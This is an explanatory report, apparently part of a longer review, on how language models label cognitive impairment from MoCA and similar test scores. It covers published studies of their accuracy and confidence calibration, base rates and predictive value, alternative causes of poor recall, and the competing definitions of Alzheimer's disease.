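Healthy people often do poorly on the MoCA's delayed recall task, a score that is particularly tempting to single out. The healthy Framingham participants recalled an average of 2.35 of the five words, and 71% recalled fewer than three. Even college graduates under 40 averaged 3.15. Muller and colleagues found this surprising, and the long examination may have contributed. Still, one word out of five is less than a standard deviation below the average of a healthy group two decades younger than the woman in the example. That score is a reason to ask about her memory, but calling it a "marked weakness" is too strong.

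### Decline needs an earlier point of comparison

A z-score compares a person with other people, but diagnosing MCI requires comparing the person with their own past. Someone who has always found drawing and mental arithmetic hard can score low without having declined.

Tsiakiri and colleagues used criteria for MCI that require both a poor result for the person's age and evidence of gradual decline. The woman's two scores are relevant only to the first requirement, and they do not establish whether she meets it.

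An earlier MoCA score would help, but the difference between two scores includes the chance error of both. With the same assumed reliability of 0.85, a change has to exceed about 3.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a fall from 27 to 24 would not be enough by itself. Practice can also raise the second score, which is why the MoCA comes in several versions. In unclear cases, Series and Burns prefer to wait and reassess the person, though they add that treatments that change the course of the disease could make delay more harmful.

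The Framingham data also include 47 participants who scored below 18, which is in the range that the MoCA's publisher gives for mild Alzheimer's disease, but reported almost no change in everyday functioning. Ten of them have since been found unimpaired after fuller testing and clinical review. The other 37 have not had that assessment, so some may have a problem that the questionnaire missed.

### How chatbots have assigned labels

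Few researchers have tested whether a chatbot can assign the right impairment label from scores. For *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to April 2026 and found 11 studies that met their criteria. Only three concerned diagnosis. Two classified brain scans, and the third was the work by Zhang, Jethani and colleagues on finding scores in notes. The review excluded conference abstracts, and the closest test of the labelling task was published as one.

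In an early test published in 2023, ChatGPT and two neuropsychologists (psychologists who specialise in assessing thinking and memory) interpreted the same results from one patient with mild Alzheimer's disease. ChatGPT described the individual scores accurately, but it did not use standardised scores or identify the most impaired ability. The neuropsychologists used standardised scores and concluded that the main problem was memory. One case cannot show how often a chatbot makes this mistake, and the 2023 models are long out of date.

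Rafiuddin, Dimmick and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Automated Neuropsychology*, tested ChatGPT-4 on 165 older people who had come to a Texas clinic for evaluation. The model received brief demographic details and results from more than a dozen tests, then classified each person as having normal changes, MCI that affects memory, MCI that does not, or dementia. The researchers supplied the means and standard deviations for every measure, so the study did not test whether ChatGPT could find suitable norms itself.

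ChatGPT chose the same label as the neuropsychologists for 66% of the people. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, because two raters who both use one label often will sometimes match even if they assign it at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.33 in this study, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, and that ChatGPT achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. Rafiuddin and colleagues did not report how often two neuropsychologists would have agreed on the same information, so it is hard to say how far the model fell short of a realistic standard.

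ChatGPT also received each person's Clinical Dementia Rating, which a clinician normally assigns after interviewing the patient and someone who knows them well. This was the only measure that predicted reasonably well whether ChatGPT and the neuropsychologists would agree. Between a randomly chosen person on whom they agreed and one on whom they disagreed, the first would have the higher (more impaired) rating 84% of the time. So ChatGPT matched the specialists best when a clinician had already recorded substantial problems. Someone who types a MoCA score into a chatbot usually has no such rating to add, and the label is hardest to choose when the score is borderline.

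By December 2024 a newer model was using standardised results, though perhaps too mechanically. In *Chatgpt as Neuropsychologists, Are We There Yet?*, Rehim, Risman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o test results from six people with epilepsy, and it judged severity from percentiles. The researchers considered this a problem because specialists do not give equal weight to norms for different abilities. They had also refined their instructions on the same cases, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

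Tests of later models have used much more information than a screening score. Hou, Bi and colleagues (*AD-CARE*, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5-mini, to label people as normal, MCI or Alzheimer's disease. The cases came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large American research project, and could include cognitive tests, daily function, biomarkers and brain scans. On their own, the models were right about 69% to 77% of the time. Always answering "MCI" would have been right for about 45% of that cohort. When the researchers added analysis tools and diagnostic guidelines, accuracy rose to 79% to 80%.

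Five neurologists and radiologists who read 100 of the ADNI cases without help were also right 69% to 77% of the time. The similar accuracy shows how hard it is to choose the label from a file. It is little evidence that the models would match specialists in a proper clinical assessment, because the readers spent a median of 59 seconds on each case and could not talk to the patient.

Language models may also be the wrong tool for turning a table of scores into a category. *Dementia-R1* (2026) tested a related task, predicting how patients would progress. On ADNI's structured data, all the language models tested did worse than a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many simple decision trees.

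MCI is a difficult label because it sits between healthy and dementia. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a model performed a related task, classifying people from German speech samples. It often classed people with MCI as healthy when they read a story aloud and as having dementia when they described a picture. Adding a task in which people recalled the story or picture reduced these errors. Some systems omit the MCI label. The instructions in *LLMCARE* (2025) told the model to answer only "Healthy" or "AD" after reading a description of a picture, so it could not express doubt or report a mild problem of unknown cause.

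### When the label comes from the score

High accuracy can also be misleading if the "correct" labels come partly from the test scores, as ADNI's diagnoses do. *Enabling Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis on Biomarker Data with Tabular LLMs* (2025) used ADNI data but left out the Mini-Mental, the Rey learning score and three other measures because they were "highly collinear with diagnostic outcomes", meaning they track the diagnosis very closely. A model given such scores can do well largely by inferring the cut-offs used to assign the labels.

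*Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) went further and created labels from scores. The study had recordings from 720 people, most of them recruited outside clinics. Many had reported their own diagnosis, and 140 had no confirmed one. The researchers replaced doubtful labels with ones derived from online tests of memory, attention or executive function. In one version, a z-score of −1.5 or lower, relative to the healthy participants, meant MCI, and −2.5 or lower meant dementia. Where a MoCA score was available, they could use that instead, with 17 or below as dementia, 18 to 25 as MCI and anything higher as healthy.

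Those MoCA bands classify the average healthy Framingham participant as having MCI, along with the woman in the invented case, regardless of how she manages in daily life. A model trained on such labels learns to predict which side of a cut-off a person falls on. If it then reports "MCI", this sounds like a clinical judgement but may only be an estimate of a test score. The model also learns any mistake in the cut-off, such as a failure to allow for age.

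Memory scores in the same study show why severity bands cannot replace information about daily life. Before relabelling, the memory tests averaged 78.8 in the dementia group, 77.2 in the MCI group and 110.2 in healthy people. The scores separated healthy people from the other two groups but did not distinguish MCI from dementia. Some of the original labels were unreliable, which may have blurred the difference, but the boundary between MCI and dementia is defined by everyday independence, which memory tests do not measure.

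Pahar and colleagues call their new labels "indirect proxies" rather than diagnoses, and they tested the trained models on 150 other people with clinical diagnoses. The best relabelling method used memory scores. It raised the models' F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as perfect) from 0.72 to 0.83 for separating healthy people from the rest, and from 0.60 to 0.68 for the three-way choice. Score-based labels were therefore more useful for training than the original mix of labels, which included many self-reported diagnoses.

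That test is much better evidence than checking the models against their own score-based labels, but it may not be fully independent of those labels. Of the 73 people with MCI or dementia in the test group, 57 had a MoCA score on record, compared with one of the 77 healthy people. If clinicians considered those scores when making their diagnoses, as memory clinics commonly do, the MoCA influenced both the training labels and the diagnoses used to grade the models.

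## Risk levels and stated confidence: how probabilities go wrong

Below the impairment label, the invented report gives the woman a "HIGH risk of progression to dementia". The line has no number, so nobody could show that it was wrong. For her doctor to check it, the report would have to specify what might happen to her, by when, and who she is being compared with.

### What "high risk" leaves out

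In a cognitive report, "high risk" could mean that the person is probably impaired now, probably has Alzheimer's disease, or may develop dementia later. The invented report at least specifies that the risk is of progression to dementia. The printed report from Kang and colleagues' Hong Kong system put a HIGH risk level next to a high probability of Alzheimer's, which is a claim about the present.

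The time span matters just as much. Panegyres and colleagues report that 10% to 15% of people with MCI progress to dementia each year in clinic-based studies, and about 6% to 10% in general population studies. If those rates stayed constant, between 27% and 56% would have dementia after five years. In some population studies, up to 44% of people with MCI had returned to normal a year later. *Validation of the Slovenian version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment Scale* cites estimates of progression from 6.0% to 44.8% but gives no period for them, so the range is little more useful than the label "high".

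All of these rates describe people whom clinicians had diagnosed with MCI, but the woman has only a low score. *Mini-Cog, IQCODE, MoCA, and MMSE for the Prediction of Dementia* (Stewart, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) found too little evidence to say that brief assessments predict dementia in primary care. Researchers have built separate tools for estimating future risk. *Systematic review of dementia risk screening tools* (2025) recommends two of them, but only for people from midlife up to the age of 80. One is built around cardiovascular risk factors and the other around lifestyle, and neither is a memory test.

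The same risk can be called high or low depending on the comparison group. A 10% chance of dementia is high compared with a neighbour's 2%, but low compared with the 20% of someone else in the waiting room.

"High" can also reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. A standard result in medical decision theory gives the probability above which it makes sense to act:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

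Here "harm" is how much acting hurts someone who does not have the condition, and "benefit" is how much it helps someone who does. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A 15% chance of impairment would then justify an appointment, but telling the woman that she is probably impaired would be misleading.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether models adjust their risk labels to the relative seriousness of missed cases and false alarms. Four models from 2024, two versions each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, each read the records of 768 women and labelled them HIGH or LOW risk for diabetes. The instructions stated how much worse one type of error was than the other, using 11 ratios and three wordings. A model should choose HIGH more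 often as missed cases become more serious, and LOW more often as false alarms do. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both consistently. The models mostly reacted to a larger number in much the same way, whichever error it referred to.

Liu and colleagues could recover each woman's diabetes risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as conventional statistical methods predict it. The models went wrong when they had to combine that risk with the seriousness of misses and false alarms to give a one-word risk level. When the seriousness of these errors wasn't mentioned, the smaller Llama model rated as HIGH 88% of the women with a positive diabetes label and 51% of the others. Someone who asks for a risk level without discussing how serious each error would be still gets a trade-off between misses and false alarms that nobody chose.

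### What a positive screen means for 1,000 people

The chance that the woman is impaired now is easier to estimate than her chance of future dementia. Bayes' rule combines the test's sensitivity and specificity with the base rate to give the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive screen who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

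Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60. The table shows the results at two base rates. The lower rate might apply to a routine check-up, and the higher to a clinic for people with memory complaints.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People with impairment | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 450 |
| People without impairment | 900 | 500 |
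| Of these, flagged | 360 | 200 |
| Everyone flagged | 450 | 650 |
| Share of flagged people who are impaired | 20% | 69% |

Among people with a positive screen, 20% are impaired at the check-up and 69% at the clinic. The invented request gave the woman's age, schooling and scores but not where she took the test, so a model has no basis for choosing between the two figures.

Base rates differ this much between real settings. Boza, Ulate‐Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal cut‐off scores for mild cognitive impairment and dementia*, studied 516 memory-clinic patients in Costa Rica, of whom 260 had MCI and 108 had mild dementia. At that base rate of 71%, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 85%. *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) use in general practice for the early detection* cites an American study of 872 primary care patients with no suspected impairment. The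 researchers diagnosed impairment in 20.8% of them, and at that base rate the positive predictive value would be 37%.

In the general-practice study's sample, 62% of people scored in the MoCA's range for mild impairment. A model could easily misuse a figure like this as a base rate, but the share of people who screen positive can be far higher than the share who have the condition. A test with a specificity of 0.60 flags 40% of people even if none of them is impaired.

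The sensitivity and specificity in this example are close to published values for the MoCA. *Accuracy of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment Tool for Detecting Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Islam and Hashem, 2023) pooled 13 studies and found a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 58.8% at the original cut-off of 26. Using those figures in the formula again gives 20% and 69%.

The pooled values are uncertain because the included studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. *Machine Learning Integration of Eye-Tracking and Cognitive Screening for Detecting Cognitive Impairment* notes that most of these studies were case-control studies, which recruit people with and without the condition separately and tend to leave out doubtful cases. In that paper's sample of people with lasting symptoms after COVID-19, the same cut-off had lower sensitivity and higher specificity than the pooled values.

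Some researchers have measured the positive predictive value directly. *How to choose the most appropriate cognitive test to evaluate cognitive complaints* lists a study of 107 people, 8% with dementia and 19% with MCI, in which 56% of those who scored below 26 on the MoCA were impaired. The 95% interval runs from 40% to 71%, so even this direct measurement is imprecise.

### A near miss is weaker evidence than a very low score

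These calculations treat the woman's 24 like any other score below 26, including a 12. Islam and Hashem report sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off from 18 to 29. Subtracting the figures for one cut-off from those for another gives a rough estimate of how common the scores between them were.

| MoCA score | People with MCI | People without MCI | Chance of MCI at a 10% base rate | Chance of MCI at a 50% base rate |
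|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or more | 6.3% | 58.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23 to 25 | 20.2% | 32.5% | 6% | 38% |
| 22 or less | 73.5% | 8.7% | 48% | 89% |

Scores from 23 to 25 were more common among people without MCI than among people with it. Based on these figures, a score of 24 would lower the estimated chance of MCI from 10% to 6% at the check-up and from 50% to 38% at the clinic, even though it counts as a positive screen. Most of the test's power to detect MCI came from much lower scores.

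The subtraction is rough because the pooled figures for different cut-offs may come from different sets of studies. It also ignores the woman's age and poor delayed recall, which would raise the estimate. But a report that applies the average positive predictive value to someone just below the cut-off will probably overstate her chance of being impaired.

### People also overestimate

Doctors may not catch an inflated risk level, because many of them make the same mistake, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the best-known example, breast cancer screening. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women with one positive mammogram have cancer. When asked for this figure, many people, including physicians, give the sensitivity instead.

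In 2023, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared a language model with 553 American clinicians on five cases. For a patient with possible pneumonia, the model estimated the probability before the test at 72% and the clinicians at 80%, while the reference range was 25% to 42%. After a positive test, the median estimate was 95% for both the model and the clinicians, while the reference range was 46% to 65%. Across the five cases, the model was more accurate than the clinicians after a positive result in two and less accurate in one, so a doctor's own estimate would not have been a reliable check on the model's.

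Printing the test's accuracy in the report may not help much either. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites an experiment in which physicians correctly estimated the probability of disease 8% of the time when given sensitivity and specificity, and 73% of the time when given a graph.

### The chance of disease and confidence in an answer

A model can also attach a percentage to its own answer, such as "mild cognitive impairment (confidence: 85%)". This is supposed to be the probability that the answer is correct, but it is easy to confuse with the probability that the person has a disorder. One can be high when the other is low. If someone has a 20% chance of being impaired, the better answer to a yes-or-no question is "not impaired", and a model should give that answer with 80% confidence.

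With three possible labels, even the most likely one can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose the evidence supports a 45% chance of MCI, a 35% chance of normal ageing and a 20% chance of dementia. "MCI" is the best single label, but the report should state that its confidence is 45%. If it prints only the label, readers can't tell that the label is probably wrong.

Language models also calculate a probability for each possible next word, but a high probability may only mean that the word is common in similar texts. The subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", warns against confusing this with the chance of disease before testing.

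### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and measure the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each:

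expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In a hypothetical set of 20 reports, the model gives ten of its labels 90% confidence, and seven are right. It gives the other ten 60% confidence, and eight are right. Stated confidence differs from accuracy by 0.2 in each group, so the average error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

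The calibration error depends on how the reports are grouped. If all 20 were in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the error would be zero. A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. If half of the people in a clinic have MCI, a model that always answers "MCI, 50% confidence" is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell any two patients apart.

Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, while a right answer given with the same confidence adds 0.01.

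### GPT-4-turbo on cognitive test records

*Can ChatGPT Diagnose Alzheimer's Disease?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, February 2025) is the most direct test of stated confidence on cognitive scores. It used GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old, and 9,300 records from 1,480 participants in the ADNI research project. For each record, the model had to answer "normal", "MCI" or "Alzheimer's disease" and state its confidence. In one condition it saw only the results of cognitive and functional tests, which included the Mini-Mental and the Rey word list but not the MoCA. The researchers ran everything five times, with and without 100 labelled examples of each diagnosis, and also measured the model's performance on only its more confident answers.

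| Answers counted | Accuracy, no examples | Calibration error, no examples | Accuracy, with examples | Calibration error, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 25% or more | 54.6% | 0.19 | 73.6% | 0.10 |
| Confidence of 50% or more | 55.2% | 0.23 | 74.2% | 0.11 |
| Confidence of 75% or more | 54.6% | 0.33 | 80.9% | 0.14 |

Without examples, the model was right about 55% of the time. Clinicians had labelled 4,590 of the 9,300 records as MCI, so answering "MCI" every time would have been right for 49%. Answers given with at least 75% confidence were right no more often than the rest, so readers would have had no reason to trust a report more because it sounded sure.

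Labelled examples improved both accuracy and calibration. They also made confidence somewhat informative, since the most confident answers were now right more often. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 to 20 percentage points. ChatGPT received the records as a spreadsheet file, so it may have devised a different rule for sorting them each time. Each participant had about six records, so some labelled examples may also have come from the same people as the test records, which would make the task easier.

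Some of the test results had also helped to determine the diagnoses. *Cerebrospinal fluid amyloid-β and cerebral microbleed are associated with distinct neuropsychiatric sub-syndromes* sets out ADNI's criteria for MCI, which include a low score on delayed recall of a story, a Mini-Mental score of at least 24, and an overall Clinical Dementia Rating of 0.5. According to *Influence of alpha‐synuclein on glucose metabolism in Alzheimer's disease continuum*, participants enrolled as normal needed a rating of 0, and those with Alzheimer's dementia needed 0.5 or 1. The records Nguyen and colleagues used contained the story recall score, the Mini-Mental score, and the sum of the individual ratings used to derive the overall Clinical Dementia Rating.

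A rule that treats a sum of zero as normal should therefore separate most of the normal participants from the others at enrolment. The sum is less closely tied to the diagnosis in the many records from later visits, when the diagnosis could have changed. GPT-4-turbo still did little better than giving the same answer for every record, even though the records partly revealed the diagnosis. Someone who types in a MoCA score and a word-list score gives the model much less information.

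### Confidence on invented cases

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, found more reason to take stated confidence seriously. Nazzal wrote 45 short invented cases in which the model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and impairment related to depression. The evidence favored one side strongly, moderately or not at all, and within each level the information could be clear, conflicting or incomplete. The main model, GPT-4.1-nano, is very small, and it saw every case in three wordings, for 135 trials.

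In the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model was correct 93.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 78%. It was underconfident overall, with a calibration error of 0.15. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence about 88% of the time. Missing information lowered confidence by about five points.

The model's confidence did not drop when the information conflicted, which is where it made most of its mistakes. In cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline and some signs of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials (44%), but its average confidence was 73%. In those trials, its confidence averaged 70% when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a gap too small for a reader to notice. The nine trials were three cases in three wordings, so the exact percentage means little. The pattern in the model's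 errors is harder to dismiss, because all seven were in moderate Alzheimer-type cases, where it chose depression.

The balanced cases are closest to the woman's situation because their evidence did not settle the question. With two options and balanced evidence, confidence should be around 50%, but GPT-4.1-nano gave between 64% and 71%. It also indicated in all 27 of these trials that more information was needed, which would be more useful to a doctor than the percentage.

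Nazzal repeated the test with four other models. GPT-5.5 made no errors but its average confidence was 79%, so it was underconfident by about 21 points. GPT-5-nano was right 71% of the time, and its confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Such cases may be too easy for strong models. They included clues such as gradual decline, low mood and reports from relatives, none of which are available when a report is written from two test scores.

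### Confidence on exam questions

Exam questions test knowledge rather than judgement about a person, but they have definite answers, so researchers can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Comparing the Neuropsychology Knowledge Base of Publicly Available Large Language Models*, Kronenberger, Hutnyan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 600 practice questions for the American board examination in neuropsychology. The models' estimates of their own accuracy averaged 87.3%, but their actual accuracy averaged 71.5%.

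That average covers models of very different quality. Gemini 1.0 answered 52% correctly on the first attempt, GPT-3.5 62.5%, GPT-4 74%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 82% and o3-mini-high 87%. The average estimate of 87.3% would have been almost right for the best model and far too high for the weakest. All five are old by late 2026, so the 15.8-point gap should not be applied to current models. However, Kronenberger and colleagues found that even the better models made mistakes in test interpretation and diagnostic reasoning, both of which a cognitive report requires.

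*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found a clear difference between newer and older models in how closely confidence matched accuracy on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly, with an average confidence of 81%. GPT-4o answered 78% correctly with 91% confidence, and the small open model Mistral-7B answered 50% correctly with 99% confidence. When the researchers added a warning that details might be missing, confidence barely changed in any of the models.

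The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information". GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. GPT-5's average confidence appropriately fell, but only to 69%, which was still far too high. The test is somewhat unfair because the questions contained enough information to answer them, so "none of the above" might have been a more reasonable choice for a model that knew the missing answer. The test still shows how readily models pick from the options they are given, and a request for a report with four risk levels includes no option to decline.

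### How far to trust a stated percentage

Newer models are better calibrated on average, but with exceptions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 general questions, some of which nobody could answer without inside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence in each answer would score about 0.19, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.37, although it was one of the newest. People who use a free or built-in chatbot may well be using one of the smaller models.

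Good calibration on general questions may not carry over to medical cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini to diagnose skin conditions from photographs and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Over 318 cases, each model's confidence averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 and correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.18 for Claude and below 0.1 for the other two). A clinic that sent a specialist only the cases a model rated low-confidence would have missed many of the hard ones.

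Stated confidence sometimes contains information, as in Nazzal's cases, and sometimes almost none, as in the skin photographs and in GPT-4-turbo's answers without examples. Nobody can tell which from the percentage alone. Before a clinic relies on stated confidence, someone has to compare it with confirmed diagnoses for the same model and the same kind of request.

The patients have to be similar too, because calibration depends on the base rate. A model that gives every person with a positive screen a 69% chance of impairment would be perfectly calibrated in the clinic where half of the people are impaired. At the check-up, where 20% of those with a positive screen are impaired, the same estimate would be 49 points too high. The labelled examples that Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo contained equal numbers of normal, MCI and Alzheimer's records, so two-thirds of the records came from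 impaired people. Examples like these may improve a model's answers on research records but still lead it to greatly overestimate impairment among people at a family doctor's check-up.

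## Disease-suggestive interpretations: from a memory score to Alzheimer's

Below the risk level, the invented report names a disease. It describes the woman's delayed recall as "consistent with early Alzheimer's disease". The reasoning behind that line would go something like this:

1. Her delayed recall is low.
2. Low delayed recall is typical of early Alzheimer's disease.
3. So her result suggests Alzheimer's disease.

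The first statement is shaky because healthy people often forget most of the MoCA's five words. Even if it were solid, the third statement wouldn't follow from the second, because the second is about people who have the disease and the third is about people who have a low score. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people at a check-up have early Alzheimer's, and that 90% of them have low delayed recall, along with 20% of everyone else. Then 45 people with the disease and 190 without it would have low recall. Low recall would be typical of Alzheimer's in this hypothetical group, but only 19% of the people with low recall would have the disease.

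The base rate is higher in a memory clinic, but most patients there who don't have Alzheimer's have some other problem. If 90% of the patients with Alzheimer's and 60% of the rest had low recall, a low score would raise the chance of Alzheimer's only from 50% to 60%. Studies that compare Alzheimer's patients with healthy volunteers therefore make low recall look more informative than it is in a clinic.

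Google's Bard, an early chatbot, made a similar mistake on a related task. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, describe a test in which Bard read transcripts of 71 people describing a picture. It correctly labelled 89% of the people with Alzheimer's, but it also gave that label to 58% of the healthy speakers with one set of instructions and 64% with another. About 58% of the people it labelled as having Alzheimer's had the disease, compared with about half of the whole sample. Bard is long out of date, but Omidi and colleagues note that nobody has run a prospective, pre-registered trial of any language-model screening method in a clinical screening population.

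### What a memory pattern can show

Poor delayed recall can suggest Alzheimer's because the disease usually starts in areas the brain needs to store new memories. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 statement by Belgian experts, describes two proteins that build up in the brain, amyloid and tau. Tau is more closely related to symptoms, and it typically appears early in two of these memory areas, the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus.

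A hint can help someone recall a word only if the word was stored in memory. Clinicians therefore regard recall that stays poor despite hints as more typical of Alzheimer's, and recall that improves with hints as more typical of depression or damage to small blood vessels.

The MoCA can provide some of this information. For each missed word, the examiner can offer a category hint and then a choice of three words. Words recalled with this help don't count towards the total out of 30, but a supplementary memory score gives three points for a word recalled freely, two for a word recalled after a category hint and one for a word picked from the choices. The woman recalled one word freely, so the invented report would contain "1/5" whether or not hints helped her with the rest. Her memory score would be 11 out of 15 if category hints brought back the other four words, but 3 if no hint helped.

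Five words are still too few to be conclusive. Someone who remembers nothing has a one-in-three chance of guessing each word correctly, so in four guesses they will get at least one right about 80% of the time.

The recognition part of the Rey test is more informative because it has 30 words, 15 from the list and 15 new ones. If the woman said yes to 13 of the list words and only one of the new ones, she must have stored much of the list, even though she could recall only four words. If she said yes to eight list words and six new ones, she did little better than guessing. The person who asked for the report did not enter her recognition results.

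Poor recognition can also mean that she never took the words in, which her scores on the learning trials might reveal.

Even a clear storage problem points to a part of the brain, not to a particular disease. A stroke or a build-up of another protein, TDP-43, can also damage the hippocampus. In older people, TDP-43 build-up can cause slow memory loss very similar to that of Alzheimer's.

Alzheimer's can also leave memory fairly intact at first. Bellio and colleagues describe forms that begin with problems in vision, language, movement or executive functions. A report that treats memory loss as the defining sign of Alzheimer's could miss people with these forms.

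### Other explanations for her score

Several common problems could lower the woman's recall, and a doctor would need different information to check each one.

| Possible cause | How it can lower recall | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Slows thinking and makes it hard to concentrate | Her mood and interests, whether they changed before her memory did, and a repeat test after treatment |
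| Poor sleep | Weakens attention while she learns the words | Sleep habits, snoring and daytime sleepiness, with a sleep study if these suggest apnoea |
| Medicines | Sedatives slow thinking, and some drugs for allergies or bladder problems interfere with memory | A full list with doses and start dates, and a repeat test after a prescriber changes one |
| Hearing loss | She mishears the words | A hearing check, and whether she could repeat the words straight after hearing them |
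| Delirium | Attention comes and goes | Whether confusion began within hours or days, and any infection, operation or new medicine |
| Vascular disease | Slows thinking and makes stored words harder to find | Past strokes, sudden drops in ability, changes in walking, and a brain scan |
| Testing in a second language | Makes the words harder to take in and to find | Her first language, and a test in that language with suitable norms |

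Her scores help only slightly. She lost just two or three points outside the recall task, so she was probably paying attention for most of the test, which is some evidence against delirium. The scores contain almost nothing about her sleep, mood or medicines.

Delirium is the most urgent possibility in the table, because the cause may be an infection that needs same-day treatment. A family that reads "early Alzheimer's" might wait weeks to see a neurologist.

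Finding another cause doesn't rule out Alzheimer's either. Depression can be an early symptom of dementia, and many older people have both Alzheimer's and vascular damage. If the woman takes a nightly sedative, her doctor might reduce it and test her again before deciding how much it explains. Models can also favour the treatable explanation too much. In Nazzal's invented cases, every error GPT-4.1-nano made was choosing depression over Alzheimer-type decline.

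### What counts as Alzheimer's disease

*Modernizing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* explains that criteria published in 1984 let doctors diagnose "probable" Alzheimer's from symptoms, while "definite" Alzheimer's still required an autopsy. Criteria from 2011 also allow a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's dementia without biomarkers, but they require dementia, a gradual onset, a history of worsening and no strong evidence of another cause. The details typed in about the woman do not establish any of these.

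Biomarkers have since become central to the definition. *Revised criteria for the diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Alzheimer's Association's workgroup revised its criteria because doctors can now treat the disease by targeting amyloid and can use biomarkers to diagnose it in living patients. The revised criteria allow diagnosis from biomarkers alone, but *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* notes that the workgroup did not intend the criteria as a guideline for clinical practice.

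The International Working Group also requires symptoms, and its 46 experts would diagnose Alzheimer's only in people who have MCI or dementia (MDedge, 2024). *Changing definitions of disease* lists the symptom patterns the group accepts, including a memory-led one and several that affect language, vision or behaviour. For biomarker evidence, the group asks for a brain scan or spinal fluid test that shows amyloid or tau, and it may accept blood tests in future.

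The main disagreement is about whether people with abnormal biomarkers but normal thinking already have Alzheimer's disease. *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms* (Sperling, 2026) presents the Alzheimer's Association workgroup's case that they do. Amyloid and tau start to build up more than a decade before impairment is evident, and treatment may work best before the brain has lost many cells. Sperling accepts that some of these people will never become impaired, and the workgroup advises against testing people without symptoms except in research.

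*Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD* (Villain, 2025) defends the International Working Group's view that these people differ too much to share one diagnosis. Those with amyloid alone have a 5% to 31% risk of progression, while those who also have tau in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, are almost certain to progress. The Working Group calls people at low risk "asymptomatic at risk" and people at high risk "presymptomatic".

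Defining Alzheimer's by its biology makes early treatment easier to study, but telling a person with a low risk of ever becoming impaired that they have the disease could harm them. Jack and Frisoni (2026), in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup*, conclude that the differences between the two sides are not "just semantics".

The dispute would matter to the woman only after a biomarker test. If the test found amyloid but a full assessment found that her thinking was normal for her age, she would have Alzheimer's disease under the Alzheimer's Association's criteria but not under the International Working Group's. If she had amyloid and MCI with typical memory loss, both groups could diagnose Alzheimer's. If her biomarkers were normal, neither would, however few words she had recalled.

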